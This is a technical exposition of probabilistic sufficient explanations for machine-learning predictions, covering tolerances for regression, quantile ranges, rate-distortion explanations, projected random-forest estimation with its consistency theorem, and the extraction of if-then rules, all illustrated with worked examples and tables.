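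A relative tolerance sets √t to a fraction of the original output, such as 10%. This works well for prices but depends on where the scale places zero. Ten per cent of a predicted temperature of 20 °C is 2 °C. The same prediction in Fahrenheit is 68 °F, and 10% of that is 6.8 °F, or about 3.8 °C. In the linear model, a relative tolerance at (0, 0) would be zero, so only exactly equal outputs would count as the same.

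We can also avoid choosing a tolerance by fixing the probability and reporting the range. At (0, 0), the output stays within 0.82 of the prediction with 90% probability if we fix X₁, within 1.64 if we fix X₂, and within 1.84 if we fix nothing. A reader can then judge whether a difference of 0.82 matters. This shows the trade-off between length and accuracy, but we still have to choose which subset to report.

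Amoukou and Brunel call the tolerance the most challenging setting to select. Earlier, in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) left the choice of both t and δ open because the admissible error depends on the context. They suggested relating t to the variance of the prediction, which one can estimate by refitting the model on resampled data. This makes sense for a model's output, because a difference smaller than what a new training sample would produce is hardly worth explaining.

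### Explaining a prediction or a real outcome

In the definition, Y can be a model's output or the real outcome that the model tries to predict. The 2021 paper considered only the output of a model f. Amoukou and Brunel's later version also covers recorded outcomes, so it can explain data directly. For example, we could explain either the price a model predicts for a house or the price the house sold for.

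These are different tasks because features seldom determine a real outcome completely. Suppose the outcome is Y = X₁ + 0.5·X₂ + noise, where the noise is standard normal and independent of the features. At (0, 0), we explain the typical outcome, 0, and keep √t = 1. Even with both features fixed, the outcome stays within 1 of 0 only if the noise is between −1 and 1, so the SDP is 0.683. Fixing X₁ alone gives 0.629.

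For the model's output, the full set of features always scores 1, so a sufficient subset always exists. But there may be no subset, including the full set, that reaches the target for a noisy outcome. A search that starts with all the features and drops them one at a time would then fail before dropping any, and someone who saw only the low scores might attribute them to missing features rather than noise.

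An unusual outcome lowers the SDP further. If the recorded outcome at (0, 0) is 2, Y has to fall between 1 and 3, and the SDP of the full set drops to 0.157. No choice of features can explain why this outcome was so high, because the noise caused it.

Amoukou and Brunel's answer is to let the tolerance depend on the noise. They replace the range around y with a range between two *quantiles* of the outcome given all the features. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. Let q_a(x) be the value below which a share a of outcomes fall for inputs equal to x. The SDP becomes

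$$P\big(q_{\alpha_1}(x)\le Y\le q_{1-\alpha_2}(x)\;\big|\;X_S=x_S\big),\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=\alpha.$$

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, the range contains 90% of outcomes when every feature is known. The range is wider where outcomes are noisier. For delivery times, it might span five minutes for a short trip and forty for a long one.

For the linear model with noise, the 90% range at (0, 0) runs from −1.64 to 1.64, and the 95% range from −1.96 to 1.96. The SDPs are as follows.

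| Fixed features | Difference of at most 1 | 90% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.495 | 0.727 | 0.809 |
| X₁ | 0.629 | 0.859 | 0.920 |
| X₂ | 0.520 | 0.755 | 0.834 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.683 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

The quantile range makes the target reachable, because the full set of features now scores 1 − α by construction. But Amoukou and Brunel suggest setting both 1 − α and the target δ to 0.9. In this example, the full set then scores exactly 0.9 and any smaller set scores less, so no feature can be dropped. With a 95% range and the same target, X₁ alone is sufficient. When every feature matters a little, choosing a range that contains noticeably more than δ of the outcomes helps keep explanations short.

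Using a range also changes what we explain. The range depends on the features of the instance but not on its recorded outcome, so a 90% range misses that outcome one time in ten. Ibrahim Amoukou's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), therefore describes a sufficient subset as one that gives a probability of at least δ of "having the same uncertainty as with all the features". This description is slightly too strong, because the outcome only has to stay in the range with high probability. A subset could meet that condition even if the outcome became concentrated near one end of the range.

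The quantile rule has a different problem when we are explaining the model's own output. The features determine this output completely, so all its quantiles given the full instance are equal and the range shrinks to a single point. Amoukou and Brunel estimate the quantiles with a random forest, which gives the range some width. But this width measures how precisely the forest describes the model, so a more precise forest would give a stricter tolerance. A fixed tolerance, or one based on the prediction's variance, seems better in this case.

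### A test with known answers

Amoukou and Brunel tested the regression SDP on artificial data with 100 weakly correlated features. The outcome is X₁ + X₂ if X₅ ≤ 0, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. Three features therefore determine each outcome, and 95 features never matter.

Suppose X₅ is positive. If we fix X₃ and X₄ but not X₅, there is roughly an even chance that the outcome will be X₁ + X₂ instead, which is seldom close to the original. The SDP is therefore not far above one half, so an explanation must also include X₅ to meet a target of 0.9.

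They compared the sufficient subsets with SHAP, LIME and INVASE, a method that trains neural networks to select features. For SHAP and LIME, they kept the three features with the largest scores.

| Method | Relevant features found | Share of selected features that were irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient subsets | 99% | 2% |
| INVASE | 99% | 87% |
| SHAP | 73% | 27% |
| LIME | 50% | 49% |

The test shows that the regression SDP can find a feature that acts only as a switch, without a preset number of features. The test also favours the SDP, since the correct answer for each instance is itself a small sufficient subset. The outcome has no noise, so the exact quantile range would have had zero width, and the tolerance came from the forest's imprecision. The test therefore does not measure how well the quantile rule handles noisy outcomes.

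### Squared differences without a tolerance

A tolerance, like a decision threshold, divides outputs sharply. An output that differs by 0.99 counts as the same when √t = 1, and one that differs by 1.01 counts as different. Macdonald and colleagues avoid this by averaging the squared difference. For a classifier whose score f lies between 0 and 1, they define the *expected distortion* of a subset as

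$$D(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\big(f(x)-f(z)\big)^2\right],$$

where z has the fixed values on S and random values elsewhere. They then look for the smallest subset whose distortion is at most some limit ε:

$$R(\varepsilon)=\min\{|S|:D(S)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

This is a *rate-distortion* problem, named after the theory of lossy data compression. The subset is a compressed description of the input, its size is the rate, and the distortion is how much of the model's output the subset fails to preserve.

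For a yes/no classifier with outputs 1 and 0, the squared difference is 1 when the decision changes and 0 otherwise. Its average is the probability of a change, so

$$D(S)=\frac{1-\mathrm{SDP}}{2}.$$

A subset then has an SDP of at least δ exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. The two measures are the same up to scale if they use the same distribution for the free features.

For continuous outputs, they can disagree. Macdonald and colleagues split the distortion into two parts, which come from the average output and from the variation around it. Without the factor of one half, the split is

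$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(z)-f(x))^2\big]=\big(\text{average output}-f(x)\big)^2+\text{variance of the output}.$$

| Instance | Fixed features | Squared error of the average | Variance | Expected squared difference | SDP with √t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.629 |
| (0, 0) | X₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.954 |
| (0, 0) | X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.683 |
| (0, 3) | none | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.315 |
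| (0, 3) | X₁ | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.159 |
| (0, 3) | X₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.683 |

The expected prediction reflects only the third column, so it cannot distinguish the subsets at (0, 0). At (0, 3), the squared difference ranks X₁ above the empty set, but the SDP ranks it below. Fixing X₁ makes very large differences rarer, which lowers the average squared difference. It also makes the outputs cluster around 0 instead of 1.5, so small differences become rarer too, which lowers the SDP.

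Which ranking is better depends on the use. The squared difference is more suitable when an error twice as large is much worse, since the SDP doesn't take that into account. But a few extreme completions can dominate the squared difference even when nearly all the others match the prediction. The SDP is also easier for most people to interpret, because it can be stated as "within 1 of the prediction 95% of the time" rather than as a distortion of 0.125.

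The squared difference also allows a faster search. Macdonald and colleagues give every feature a relevance s between 0 and 1 and blend its original value with a random one:

$$z_i=s_i\,x_i+(1-s_i)\,n_i.$$

A relevance of 1 fixes the feature and a relevance of 0 leaves it free. Gradient descent then minimises the distortion plus λ times the sum of the relevances by repeatedly making small changes that lower this total. A larger λ penalises relevance more heavily, which gives sparser explanations.

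For the linear model with λ = 0.2, the best relevances at (0, 0) are 0.8 for X₁ and 0.2 for X₂. At (0, 3), they are 0.8 and 0.92, so the method also gives X₂ more relevance when its value is unusual. However, a feature with a relevance of 0.2 is only partly known, so we still have to choose a cut-off to get a subset.

For neural networks, they approximate the distortion by passing a mean and a variance through the network layer by layer, treating the values that enter each layer as normally distributed. The simpler version also ignores correlations within a layer. They report that this method did better than established ones on two image datasets, particularly when the explanations were sparse. The approximation makes the search practical, but we would have to sample completions to find the actual SDP of the result.

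### A guarantee from the squared difference

A small expected squared difference does guarantee a high SDP. Let E be the expected squared difference given the fixed features. Whenever an output falls outside the tolerance, its squared difference divided by t is more than 1, and otherwise the ratio is at least 0. The average ratio, E/t, is therefore at least the probability of falling outside. This is Markov's inequality, and it gives

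$$\mathrm{SDP}\ge 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-f(x))^2\mid X_S=x_S\big]}{t}.$$

For X₁ at (0, 0), the bound is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, compared with an actual SDP of 0.954. For X₂, the bound is 0, which is uninformative. The bound is close to the actual SDP only when nearly every output either equals the prediction or falls just outside the tolerance, as when a yes/no output has a tolerance just below 1.

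The bound guarantees an SDP of 0.95 only if the typical difference (the square root of E) is at most 0.22√t. If we know the outputs are normally distributed around the prediction, a typical difference of up to 0.51√t is enough. The bound can therefore reject many good subsets, but any subset that passes needs no further checking.

Amoukou and colleagues give an exact formula that shows what the bound leaves out. Let d be the average squared difference, d⁻ the average among outputs within the tolerance, and d⁺ the average among those outside it. Since d is the weighted average of the other two,

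$$\mathrm{SDP}=\frac{d^+-d}{d^+-d^-}.$$

For X₁ at (0, 0), d = 0.25, d⁻ = 0.193 and d⁺ = 1.437, which give 0.954 again. If we replace d⁻ with 0 and d⁺ with t, their lowest possible values, we get Markov's bound. But to compute d⁻ and d⁺, we need to know which outputs are within the tolerance, and adding up the probabilities of those outputs gives the SDP directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining the bound than for speeding up the calculation.

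The average d is often much easier to compute than the SDP. For a decision tree with value θ_ℓ at the end of path ℓ, and P_ℓ the probability of following that path given the fixed features, it is

$$d=\sum_{\ell}P_\ell\,\theta_\ell^2-2f(x)\sum_{\ell}P_\ell\,\theta_\ell+f(x)^2.$$

For a single tree, we could compute the SDP just as easily by adding up the probabilities of the paths whose values are close enough to the prediction. The average is more useful for a sum of many trees, because squaring the sum only requires considering the trees in pairs, while the SDP depends on the values of all the trees together.

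The same bound applies to the weighted sums that Koriche and colleagues use as explanations. Their conference paper *Probabilistic Explanations for Regression Models* (2025) first extended probabilistic explanations to regressors. Their relevance error R is a quarter of the expected squared difference, so among inputs with the same weighted sum, the output is within √t of the prediction with probability at least 1 − 4R/t. If R is 0.01, at least 84% of those outputs are within 0.5 of the prediction.

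### Ranges that always hold

Logical explanations need a tolerance too. In *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Regression Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a range containing the model's prediction and returns a set of conditions that the instance meets. Every input that meets these conditions has an output in that range. The paper also solves the inverse problem of finding the smallest range that a given set of conditions guarantees.

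In the linear model, we can guarantee a finite range only by fixing both features, because a normal variable can take any value. If X₂ could only lie between −3 and 3, fixing X₁ at 0 would guarantee an output between −1.5 and 1.5. The output would stay within about 0.82 of zero with 90% probability, so rare values of X₂ account for almost half the width of the guaranteed range.

The user again chooses the range. Users of PyXAI, a software library for explanations from the French research centre CRIL, supply a range of acceptable predictions. According to its documentation, a larger range gives a smaller explanation. The range need not be symmetric. Someone explaining a loan rate of 8% might accept any lower rate but not one above 8.5%.

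Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, use a one-sided range for a classifier's confidence. An ordinary logical sufficient reason guarantees the class but may cover inputs on which the classifier's confidence is low. They therefore compute the lowest confidence among all inputs that match an explanation, and search for minimal subsets of features that keep that minimum above a level the user chooses.

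In the three-feature classifier, A alone guarantees a yes for the all-positive instance, but only with a probability of at least 0.595. To guarantee at least 0.8, we need A with either B or C, and to guarantee at least 0.9, we need all three features. In experiments on boosted trees, Chagas and colleagues found that ordinary explanations often guaranteed a confidence far below the model's confidence for the instance itself. Requiring more confidence made the explanations only modestly longer.

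If we measure the probability that this one-sided condition holds, instead of requiring that it always hold, we get the original SDP with a higher decision threshold. For example, when A is positive, there is a 0.866 chance that the yes class keeps a probability of at least 0.8, and this is the SDP of A at T = 0.8. We therefore need the regression definition only when an output can be too high as well as too low.

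The mixed instance shows how a two-sided tolerance prevents an explanation from leaving out the evidence against the decision. Positive B and C guarantee a yes, but the predicted probability stays within 0.1 of the original 0.547 in only 31% of inputs where both are positive. In the rest, A is also positive and the predicted probability is 0.978. To keep the output close to 0.547 with 90% probability, the explanation must also include the negative A, so it lists all three features.

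A regression question can also become a question about a threshold. In *Calibrated Explanations for Regression*, Löfström and colleagues (2025) let the user choose a threshold, and their method explains the probability that the true value falls on one side of it, such as the probability that a house will sell for less than 300,000. This suits a buyer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted a particular price.

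## Estimating the probability from data with a random forest

Computing an SDP has so far required a distribution for the free features and a model to run on the completions, but often we have only a table of records with their outcomes. The simplest estimate uses the records that match the instance on the fixed features. Few records match when many features are fixed, and with continuous features there may be none. Amoukou and Brunel use a random forest to decide which records are similar enough to include.

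### A forest as a weighting of records

A *random forest* is a collection of decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training records. At every node, the algorithm tries splits on a random selection of the features and keeps the one that most reduces the squared error of the predictions. For a new input, each tree predicts the average outcome of the training records in the leaf the input reaches, and the forest averages these predictions.

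As an example, suppose a single tree has nine training records. The root splits on X₁ at 0. Only the right branch, where X₁ is high, splits again, this time on X₂ at 0.

| X₁ | X₂ | Outcomes | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 0, 1 | first |
| low | high | 1, 2 | first |
| high | low | 4, 5 | second |
| high | high | 9, 10, 10 | third |

An instance with both features high lands in the third leaf, so the tree predicts (9 + 10 + 10)/3 = 9.67. This is also a weighted average of all nine outcomes, in which the records in the third leaf have weight 1/3 and the others have weight 0. In a forest of k trees, the weight of record i for an input x is

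$$w_i(x)=\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^{k}\frac{[\,\text{record } i \text{ is in the leaf of } x \text{ in tree } l\,]}{N_l(x)},$$

where N_l(x) is the number of training records in that leaf. (A record that a tree's random sample contains twice counts twice.)

Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, used the same weights to estimate a whole distribution instead of a mean. The probability that the outcome is at most v is the total weight of the records whose outcomes are at most v:

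$$\hat F(v\mid x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\,[\,Y_i\le v\,].$$

An ordinary forest stores only the average outcome of each leaf, but this version has to keep every outcome. For an input with X₁ low, the tree predicts 1, and the weights give a probability of 3/4 that the outcome is at most 1.

### Ignoring the splits on free features

These weights depend on every feature of the input, but the SDP requires a distribution given only the fixed features. We could grow a new forest on each subset of features, but that would be slow for a thousand subsets.

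A *projected forest* avoids this by reusing one forest for every subset. The idea comes from research on feature importance. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) estimated how much accuracy a forest would lose if it were retrained without a given feature. *SHAFF* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2021) then gave a faster method that works for any subset.

The method ignores a split on a free feature by sending the instance down both branches. In Amoukou and Brunel's version, the algorithm does the following in each tree:

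1. Start at the root with all the tree's training records.
2. At a split on a fixed feature, follow the instance's branch and discard every record on the other side of the split.
3. At a split on a free feature, follow both branches and discard nothing.
4. Stop at the leaves, or earlier if the next step would leave too few records.

The remaining records share the tree's weight equally, and averaging over the trees gives new weights w_i(x_S). The estimated SDP is the total weight of the records whose outcomes are close enough to the original:

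$$\widehat{\mathrm{SDP}}_S=\sum_i w_i(x_S)\,[\,(Y_i-y)^2\le t\,].$$

For a classifier, we add up the weights of the records with the same class instead.

Suppose both features of the instance are high, its outcome is y = 10, and we accept differences of up to 1.5, so √t = 1.5. Only the outcomes 9, 10 and 10 are close enough.

| Fixed features | Outcomes of the remaining records | Estimated SDP |
|---|---|---|
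| none | all nine | 3/9 |
| X₁ | 4, 5, 9, 10, 10 | 3/5 |
| X₂ | 1, 2, 9, 10, 10 | 3/5 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 9, 10, 10 | 1 |

The third row shows why the second step discards records from the whole tree. With X₂ fixed, the instance goes down both branches at the root and reaches the first and third leaves. Pooling the records in those two leaves would give 3/7, because the first leaf also contains the two records with both features low. The algorithm discards those two records when it reaches the split on X₂, even though they are in the root's other branch. Bénard and colleagues describe the same rule as an intersection. Every record also goes down both branches at a split on a free feature, and we keep only the records that reach every leaf the instance reaches.

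TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models, weights the two branches by their shares of the training records. Here the shares are 4/9 and 5/9, which would give an estimate of 5/9. But X₁ is high in 3/5 of the records where X₂ is high, compared with 5/9 of all records. TreeSHAP ignores this correlation, which the projected forest takes into account.

The difference can be large in practice. Bénard and colleagues compared several ways of estimating average outcomes when only some features are known, and used the averages to compute *Shapley effects*, which divide the variance of the outcome among the features. The correct effects add up to 0.95 in both tests. The table gives the total error over all features.

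| Method | Linear model | Model with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Projected forest | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| New forest for every subset | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Free features drawn independently of the fixed ones | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.18 | 1.49 |

Projecting the forest was nearly as accurate as growing a new one each time, and it took much less computation. However, the test concerned averages, and a method can estimate an average well without getting the whole distribution right.

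The method uses only recorded inputs and outcomes, so it doesn't need access to the model and never tests it on unrealistic inputs. It also handles continuous features without first dividing them into categories. However, it matches values only coarsely. In the example, fixing X₁ means only that X₁ is above 0, so instances with X₁ = 0.1 and X₁ = 3 get the same estimate.

### Trees that do not use a fixed feature

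In a forest, some trees may never split on a feature that we want to fix. Suppose we add to the example a second tree that splits only on X₂. When we fix X₁, this tree discards nothing and gives 3/9, so the forest's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.47. When we fix both features, the second tree gives 3/5 and the forest's estimate is 0.8. The full set of features can therefore score below 1, and even below the target.

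The effect is strongest for a feature that is informative only because it is correlated with another. The earlier model depends only on the coin flip X₁. Suppose a second feature X₂ equals X₁ 95% of the time. If both are heads, the SDP of X₂ is 0.95 under the data distribution. We grow a forest on the model's outputs, and each node considers one feature chosen at random. Half the trees split on X₁ first. Every leaf then contains a single output, so these trees stop growing. When we fix X₂, we ignore their only split and get 0.5. The other half split on X₂ first and give 0.95. The forest's estimate is the average, 0.725, about halfway between the SDP for independent features and the SDP under the data distribution.

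More records would not fix this, because splitting on X₂ would still not improve trees that start with X₁. An auditor looking for stand-ins for a protected trait could therefore miss one.

### The consistency theorem

Amoukou and Brunel prove that their estimate is *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true value as the number of records n grows. For every instance, with probability 1,

$$\sup_v\,\big|\hat F_S(v\mid x_S)-F_S(v\mid x_S)\big|\to 0.$$

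The largest gap between the estimated and true distribution functions shrinks to zero, and so does the error in the SDP, which is a difference between two values of this function. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The distribution function of the outcome, given all the features, is continuous.
- Within each leaf of the forest, this function varies less and less as n grows, and the variation tends to zero.
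- The number of trees grows no faster than some power of n, and every leaf contains at least a constant multiple of √n (ln n)^β records, for some β above 1.

The second assumption makes the records in a leaf comparable with the instance, and the third ensures there are enough of them to average. Meeting one makes the other harder to meet, because smaller leaves are more uniform but contain fewer records.

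The proof is complicated by an ordinary forest's use of the same outcomes to determine both the splits and the estimate. It therefore starts with an *honest* forest, which uses one set of records to choose the splits and a second, independent set to compute the estimate. The first step shows that the honest forest's estimate converges to the true distribution, and the second shows that the ordinary forest's estimate converges to the honest one.

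Taken literally, the first assumption excludes the output of a deterministic model. Given every feature, such an output has only one possible value, and its distribution function jumps from 0 to 1 there. The theorem therefore fits noisy recorded outcomes better than model predictions, although the method may still work well for both.

The second assumption is harder to check. *Random forest estimation of conditional distribution functions and conditional quantiles* (Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps, 2020) proves the consistency result for ordinary forests that this theorem builds on. It also shows that the assumption holds for a large class of models, including sums and many products of functions of single features. But its proof of this requires independent features, and correlated features are the main reason to prefer the data distribution.

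Amoukou and Brunel argue that a projected forest inherits the second assumption from the original forest. The argument holds if the leaves become narrow along every feature, but it can fail if the outcomes within each leaf merely become uniform. As the coin example suggests, a tree that splits only on X₁ can have perfectly uniform leaves and still give the wrong answer when we fix X₂. Bénard and colleagues avoid this problem in their proof by slightly changing how the forest grows. At each node, the algorithm has a small chance of considering only one randomly chosen feature, and each branch must receive at least a small share of the records.

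Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, so we can't use it to work out how many records are enough. Meinshausen lists the same gap among the shortcomings of his own theorem. In their main experiment, Amoukou and Brunel set the minimum leaf size to √n (ln n)^1.5 divided by 250, which is 11 records for n = 10,000. Dividing by 2.5 instead would give a minimum of 1,118. The theorem covers both choices, but the estimates could be very different at this sample size.

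The theorem doesn't give an error bar for a single instance either. In the nine-record example, the estimate of 3/5 comes from five records. If they were independent draws, the standard error would be about 0.22. The true uncertainty is harder to state, because the tree's splits depend on the same outcomes and the five records match the instance only roughly. Regrowing the forest on resampled records would show how much the estimate varies, but not whether it is systematically too low, as it is in the coin example.

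### Searching only ten features

With 100 features, there are about 10^30 subsets. Amoukou and Brunel therefore keep only the ten features on which the forest splits most often and score all 1,024 subsets of these. A complete search avoids getting stuck, as methods that drop one feature at a time can. If the estimates are accurate, it finds every minimal subset among the ten features.

The shortcut relies on a theoretical result that forests mostly split on influential features. Amoukou and Brunel report that on real datasets, ten features were always enough to find a subset with an SDP above 0.9. The ten features therefore contained a sufficient subset, but a smaller sufficient subset may include a feature outside the ten.

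The selection can drop such a feature because it counts splits over the whole forest, while the explanation concerns a single instance. A feature that matters for only 1% of inputs will get few splits, even if it decides the outcome for that instance. The selection can also drop a feature like X₂ in the coin example, which gets few splits when the forest can use X₁ instead.

Features can also matter only in combination. Suppose the outcome is X₁ × X₂, and the features are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. Wherever we split on X₁, the average outcome is 0 on both sides, and the same is true of X₂. No single split improves the prediction, although the two features together determine the outcome. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps use an example like this to show that a forest's leaves need not become uniform.

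In practice, chance differences in the data usually lead the forest to split on one feature, which makes the other useful. Amoukou and Brunel ran one test that is nearly this hard. The class depends on a point's position in a two-dimensional pattern, a third feature, Z₁, reverses the class whenever it is positive, and another 99 features are noise. No feature is informative without Z₁, and Z₁ is not informative by itself, yet the forest classified the data almost perfectly. The subsets included all the relevant features, and only 3% of the selected features were irrelevant. So an exact balance does not always prevent the method from working, at least with plenty of data.

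We could rank the features by another measure of importance, but some measures have biases of their own. In a test by Bénard and colleagues, a common measure that adds up the improvement from each split gave clear importance to two irrelevant features, only because they had 10 and 100 categories. Such features could displace relevant ones from the ten. In his thesis, Ibrahim Amoukou suggests replacing the complete search with a search of a few thousand subsets, sampled from the features that occur together on the trees' paths. This removes the fixed limit of ten but still favours features on which the forest often splits.

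### What the synthetic test measures

The earlier test with 100 features, where the value of X₅ selects either X₁ + X₂ or X₃ + X₄, used this estimator. Amoukou and Brunel grew a forest of 20 trees on 10,000 samples, and it explained 99% of the variance in new data. With the target set at 0.9, the sufficient subsets included nearly all the relevant features, while SHAP found 73% of them and LIME found half.

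Amoukou and Brunel also measured how well the selected features alone predict the outcome, using the average squared difference from the prediction that uses all the features. This error was 0.006 for INVASE, 0.02 for the sufficient subsets, 0.79 for SHAP and 5.01 for LIME, compared with an outcome variance of about 13. INVASE does well because it misses almost none of the relevant features, but it selects roughly 23 features to cover the three that matter. The squared error does not penalise the extra 20, so it is informative only alongside the share of selected features that are irrelevant.

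Keeping exactly three features gave SHAP and LIME an advantage, because three is the correct number and the limit ruled out long lists of irrelevant features. The method for finding sufficient subsets also had to determine their size.

We can work out why SHAP misses relevant features. If we treat the features as independent, the exact SHAP scores for an instance with X₅ positive are

$$\frac{x_1}{4},\quad \frac{x_2}{4},\quad \frac{3x_3}{4},\quad \frac{3x_4}{4},\quad \frac{x_3+x_4-x_1-x_2}{4}$$

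for X₁ to X₅. The model doesn't use X₁ for this instance, but X₁ still gets a score because SHAP also averages over cases where X₅ is unknown. With x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 3, the scores are 1, 0.25, 0.75, 2.25 and −0.25. The three largest in absolute value belong to X₄, X₁ and X₃, so SHAP selects the unused X₁ and leaves out the switch.

Amoukou and Brunel make the stronger claim that, when X₅ is positive, SHAP gives X₁ and X₂ more importance on average than X₃ and X₄. They report average absolute scores of about 1.5 for the first pair and 0.56 for the second. The formulas above give about 0.5 and 1.4, so the published figures may belong to instances with X₅ negative. If so, the share of relevant features that SHAP found would not change, but SHAP's mistakes would come from individual instances with unusual values, not from ranking the wrong pair first on average.

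The test also favours the new method. The switch is a threshold on one feature, which a decision tree can represent with a single split. The features have correlations of only about 0.14, so the test gives little evidence about features like X₂ in the coin example. Only five of the 100 features ever matter, which makes it easy to keep them among the ten. Earlier work had already shown that SHAP and LIME do badly on this model. Amoukou and Brunel recommend the method mainly for data on which tree-based models work well, such as ordinary tables.

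### When several subsets are sufficient

A complete search often returns many minimal subsets, and tie-breaking rules keep only one of them. Amoukou and Brunel instead summarise them all with each feature's *local explanatory importance*, the share of the minimal subsets that contain it. In a second version, they count only the minimal subsets with the fewest features.

In the test with the reversing feature Z₁, one instance has two minimal subsets, each containing Z₁ and one of the two position features. Z₁ therefore has an importance of 1, and each position feature has 0.5. Noise features score 0, so the list of nonzero scores is shorter than with SHAP. Some of these zeros are automatic, because the search covers only ten features and all others must score 0.

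Another example comes from simulated medical records for lung cancer. One patient's diagnosis has many minimal subsets, including smoking together with coughing. Coughing appears in 80% of them, which Amoukou and Brunel take as evidence that it is the most important feature for this patient. Coughing helps predict the diagnosis, but it is a symptom, so the score would not help anyone looking for the cause of the disease.

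The two versions can give different importances. For the all-positive instance of the three-feature classifier at δ = 1, the minimal subsets are {A} and {B, C}. Each feature appears in one of the two, so all three have an importance of 0.5, although A alone is enough. If we count only the smallest subsets, A has an importance of 1, while B and C have 0.

Amoukou and Brunel take an importance of 1 to mean that the feature is necessary to keep the prediction. This is false for the second version, because the decision for the all-positive instance would still be yes if A were negative. For the first version, it is true when the target is 1, for the reason given earlier about logical sufficient reasons, but not always when the target is lower.

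Counting subsets also inflates the importance of a feature that can be paired with any of several similar features. Suppose A alone reaches the target, and so does B together with any one of nine nearly identical features. B appears in nine of the ten minimal subsets, so its importance is 0.9, while A's is only 0.1, even though A alone is the shortest explanation. Counting only the smallest subsets would raise A's importance to 1 but would hide the explanations that include B.

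## From a subset to an if-then rule

In the test where the sign of X₅ decides which other features matter, one instance has X₃ = −3.64, X₄ = −4.41 and X₅ = 0.68. These three features form its smallest sufficient subset, but the subset does not show how far each value could move before the output changed. X₅ could take any positive value without affecting the output, while changing X₃ or X₄ would change the output by the same amount. Amoukou and Brunel therefore extend the subset to an if-then rule, which gives each fixed feature a range instead of a single value.

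A *sufficient rule* starts from a smallest subset S. It is the largest box L around the instance's fixed values in which every point has an SDP of at least δ:

$$L=\prod_{i\in S}[a_i,b_i],\qquad x_S\in L,\qquad \mathrm{SDP}_S(y;z,t)\ge\delta\ \text{ for every } z \text{ with } z_S\in L.$$

Here y is still the output for the original instance, so every point in the box must give roughly that output. "Largest" can mean the box's geometric volume or the share of inputs inside it. The share is easier to work with, because a condition like X₅ > 0 has no upper limit and makes the volume infinite.

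In the linear model X₁ + 0.5·X₂, X₁ alone is sufficient for the instance (0, 0) if we accept differences of up to 1 and set δ = 0.9. Its SDP is 0.954 when X₁ is 0 and falls as X₁ moves away from 0, reaching 0.9 at about ±0.35. So the rule is that if X₁ is between −0.35 and 0.35, the output is within 1 of zero with at least 90% probability.

A rule adds nothing to a subset of yes/no features. If a rule's range included both values of such a feature, the SDP would reach δ for each value and therefore on average, so the subset would be sufficient without that feature. For the lung cancer patient in the simulated records, one rule is "smoking and coughing". Amoukou and Brunel report that it covers 46% of cases and is right for 93% of them.

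### A guarantee at every point

Anchors also returns rules, but each rule needs to reach the target only on average over the inputs that satisfy it. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up Anchors by reusing earlier rules, formally defines the objective. Among the rules that reach the target precision with high confidence, Anchors looks for the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of inputs that satisfy it.

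Suppose a lender approves 99% of applicants with no missed payments and 60% of those with one. Of the applicants with at most one missed payment, 80% have none. The rule "at most one missed payment" then has a precision of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.912, which meets a target of 0.9. An approved applicant with one missed payment could receive this rule as an explanation, although the lender refuses 40% of such applicants. A sufficient rule could not include both groups. The rule for the first group would be "no missed payments", and applicants in the second group would need an explanation with more features.

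The same thing happens in the linear model. An average guarantee would let X₁ range from about −0.61 to 0.61, although the SDP at either end is only 0.78. Searching for high coverage makes this more likely, because values with a high SDP in the middle can offset those with a low SDP at the edges.

Even at a point that meets the guarantee, up to 1 − δ of the inputs may get a different output. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) offers an absolute guarantee by widening the values in a logical sufficient reason to ranges in which every input gets the same prediction. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) finds such ranges more efficiently by solving a sequence of optimisation problems instead of moving the limits step by step.

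### Merging the forest's leaves

A continuous feature has infinitely many values, so we cannot check the SDP at each one. But the projected forest's estimate of the SDP is constant within small boxes, or *cells*, so we only need to check a finite number of cells. The search for a rule starts from the instance's own cell and tries to add others where the estimated SDP also reaches δ.

A forest of 20 trees with 100 leaves each could have up to 10^40 cells. Ibrahim Amoukou therefore considers only cells that contain at least one training record, so there are never more cells to check than training records.

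The cells that reach δ seldom form a box together, and finding the largest box among them is a hard geometric problem when there are many features. The thesis uses an approximate method called *simulated annealing*:

1. Propose a box around the instance's cell, with limits drawn at random from those of the cells that reach δ.
2. Reject the box if it contains a training record from any other cell.
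3. Otherwise, move to the new box if it is larger than the current one. If it is smaller, move to it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
4. Repeat many times and return the largest box found.

Moving to a smaller box now and then helps the search escape from dead ends.

The second step checks only regions that contain training records. Suppose age is the only fixed feature, the instance is 45 years old, and the cells for ages 20–30 and 40–50 both reach δ. If the training data contain nobody in their thirties, the search can return "age 20 to 50". In practice, the guarantee covers only the training records in the box, and it depends on the accuracy of the forest's estimates.

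For the instance from the switch model, Amoukou and Brunel obtained this rule:

$$X_5>0,\qquad -4.45\le X_4\le -4.06,\qquad -3.67\le X_3\le -3.58.$$

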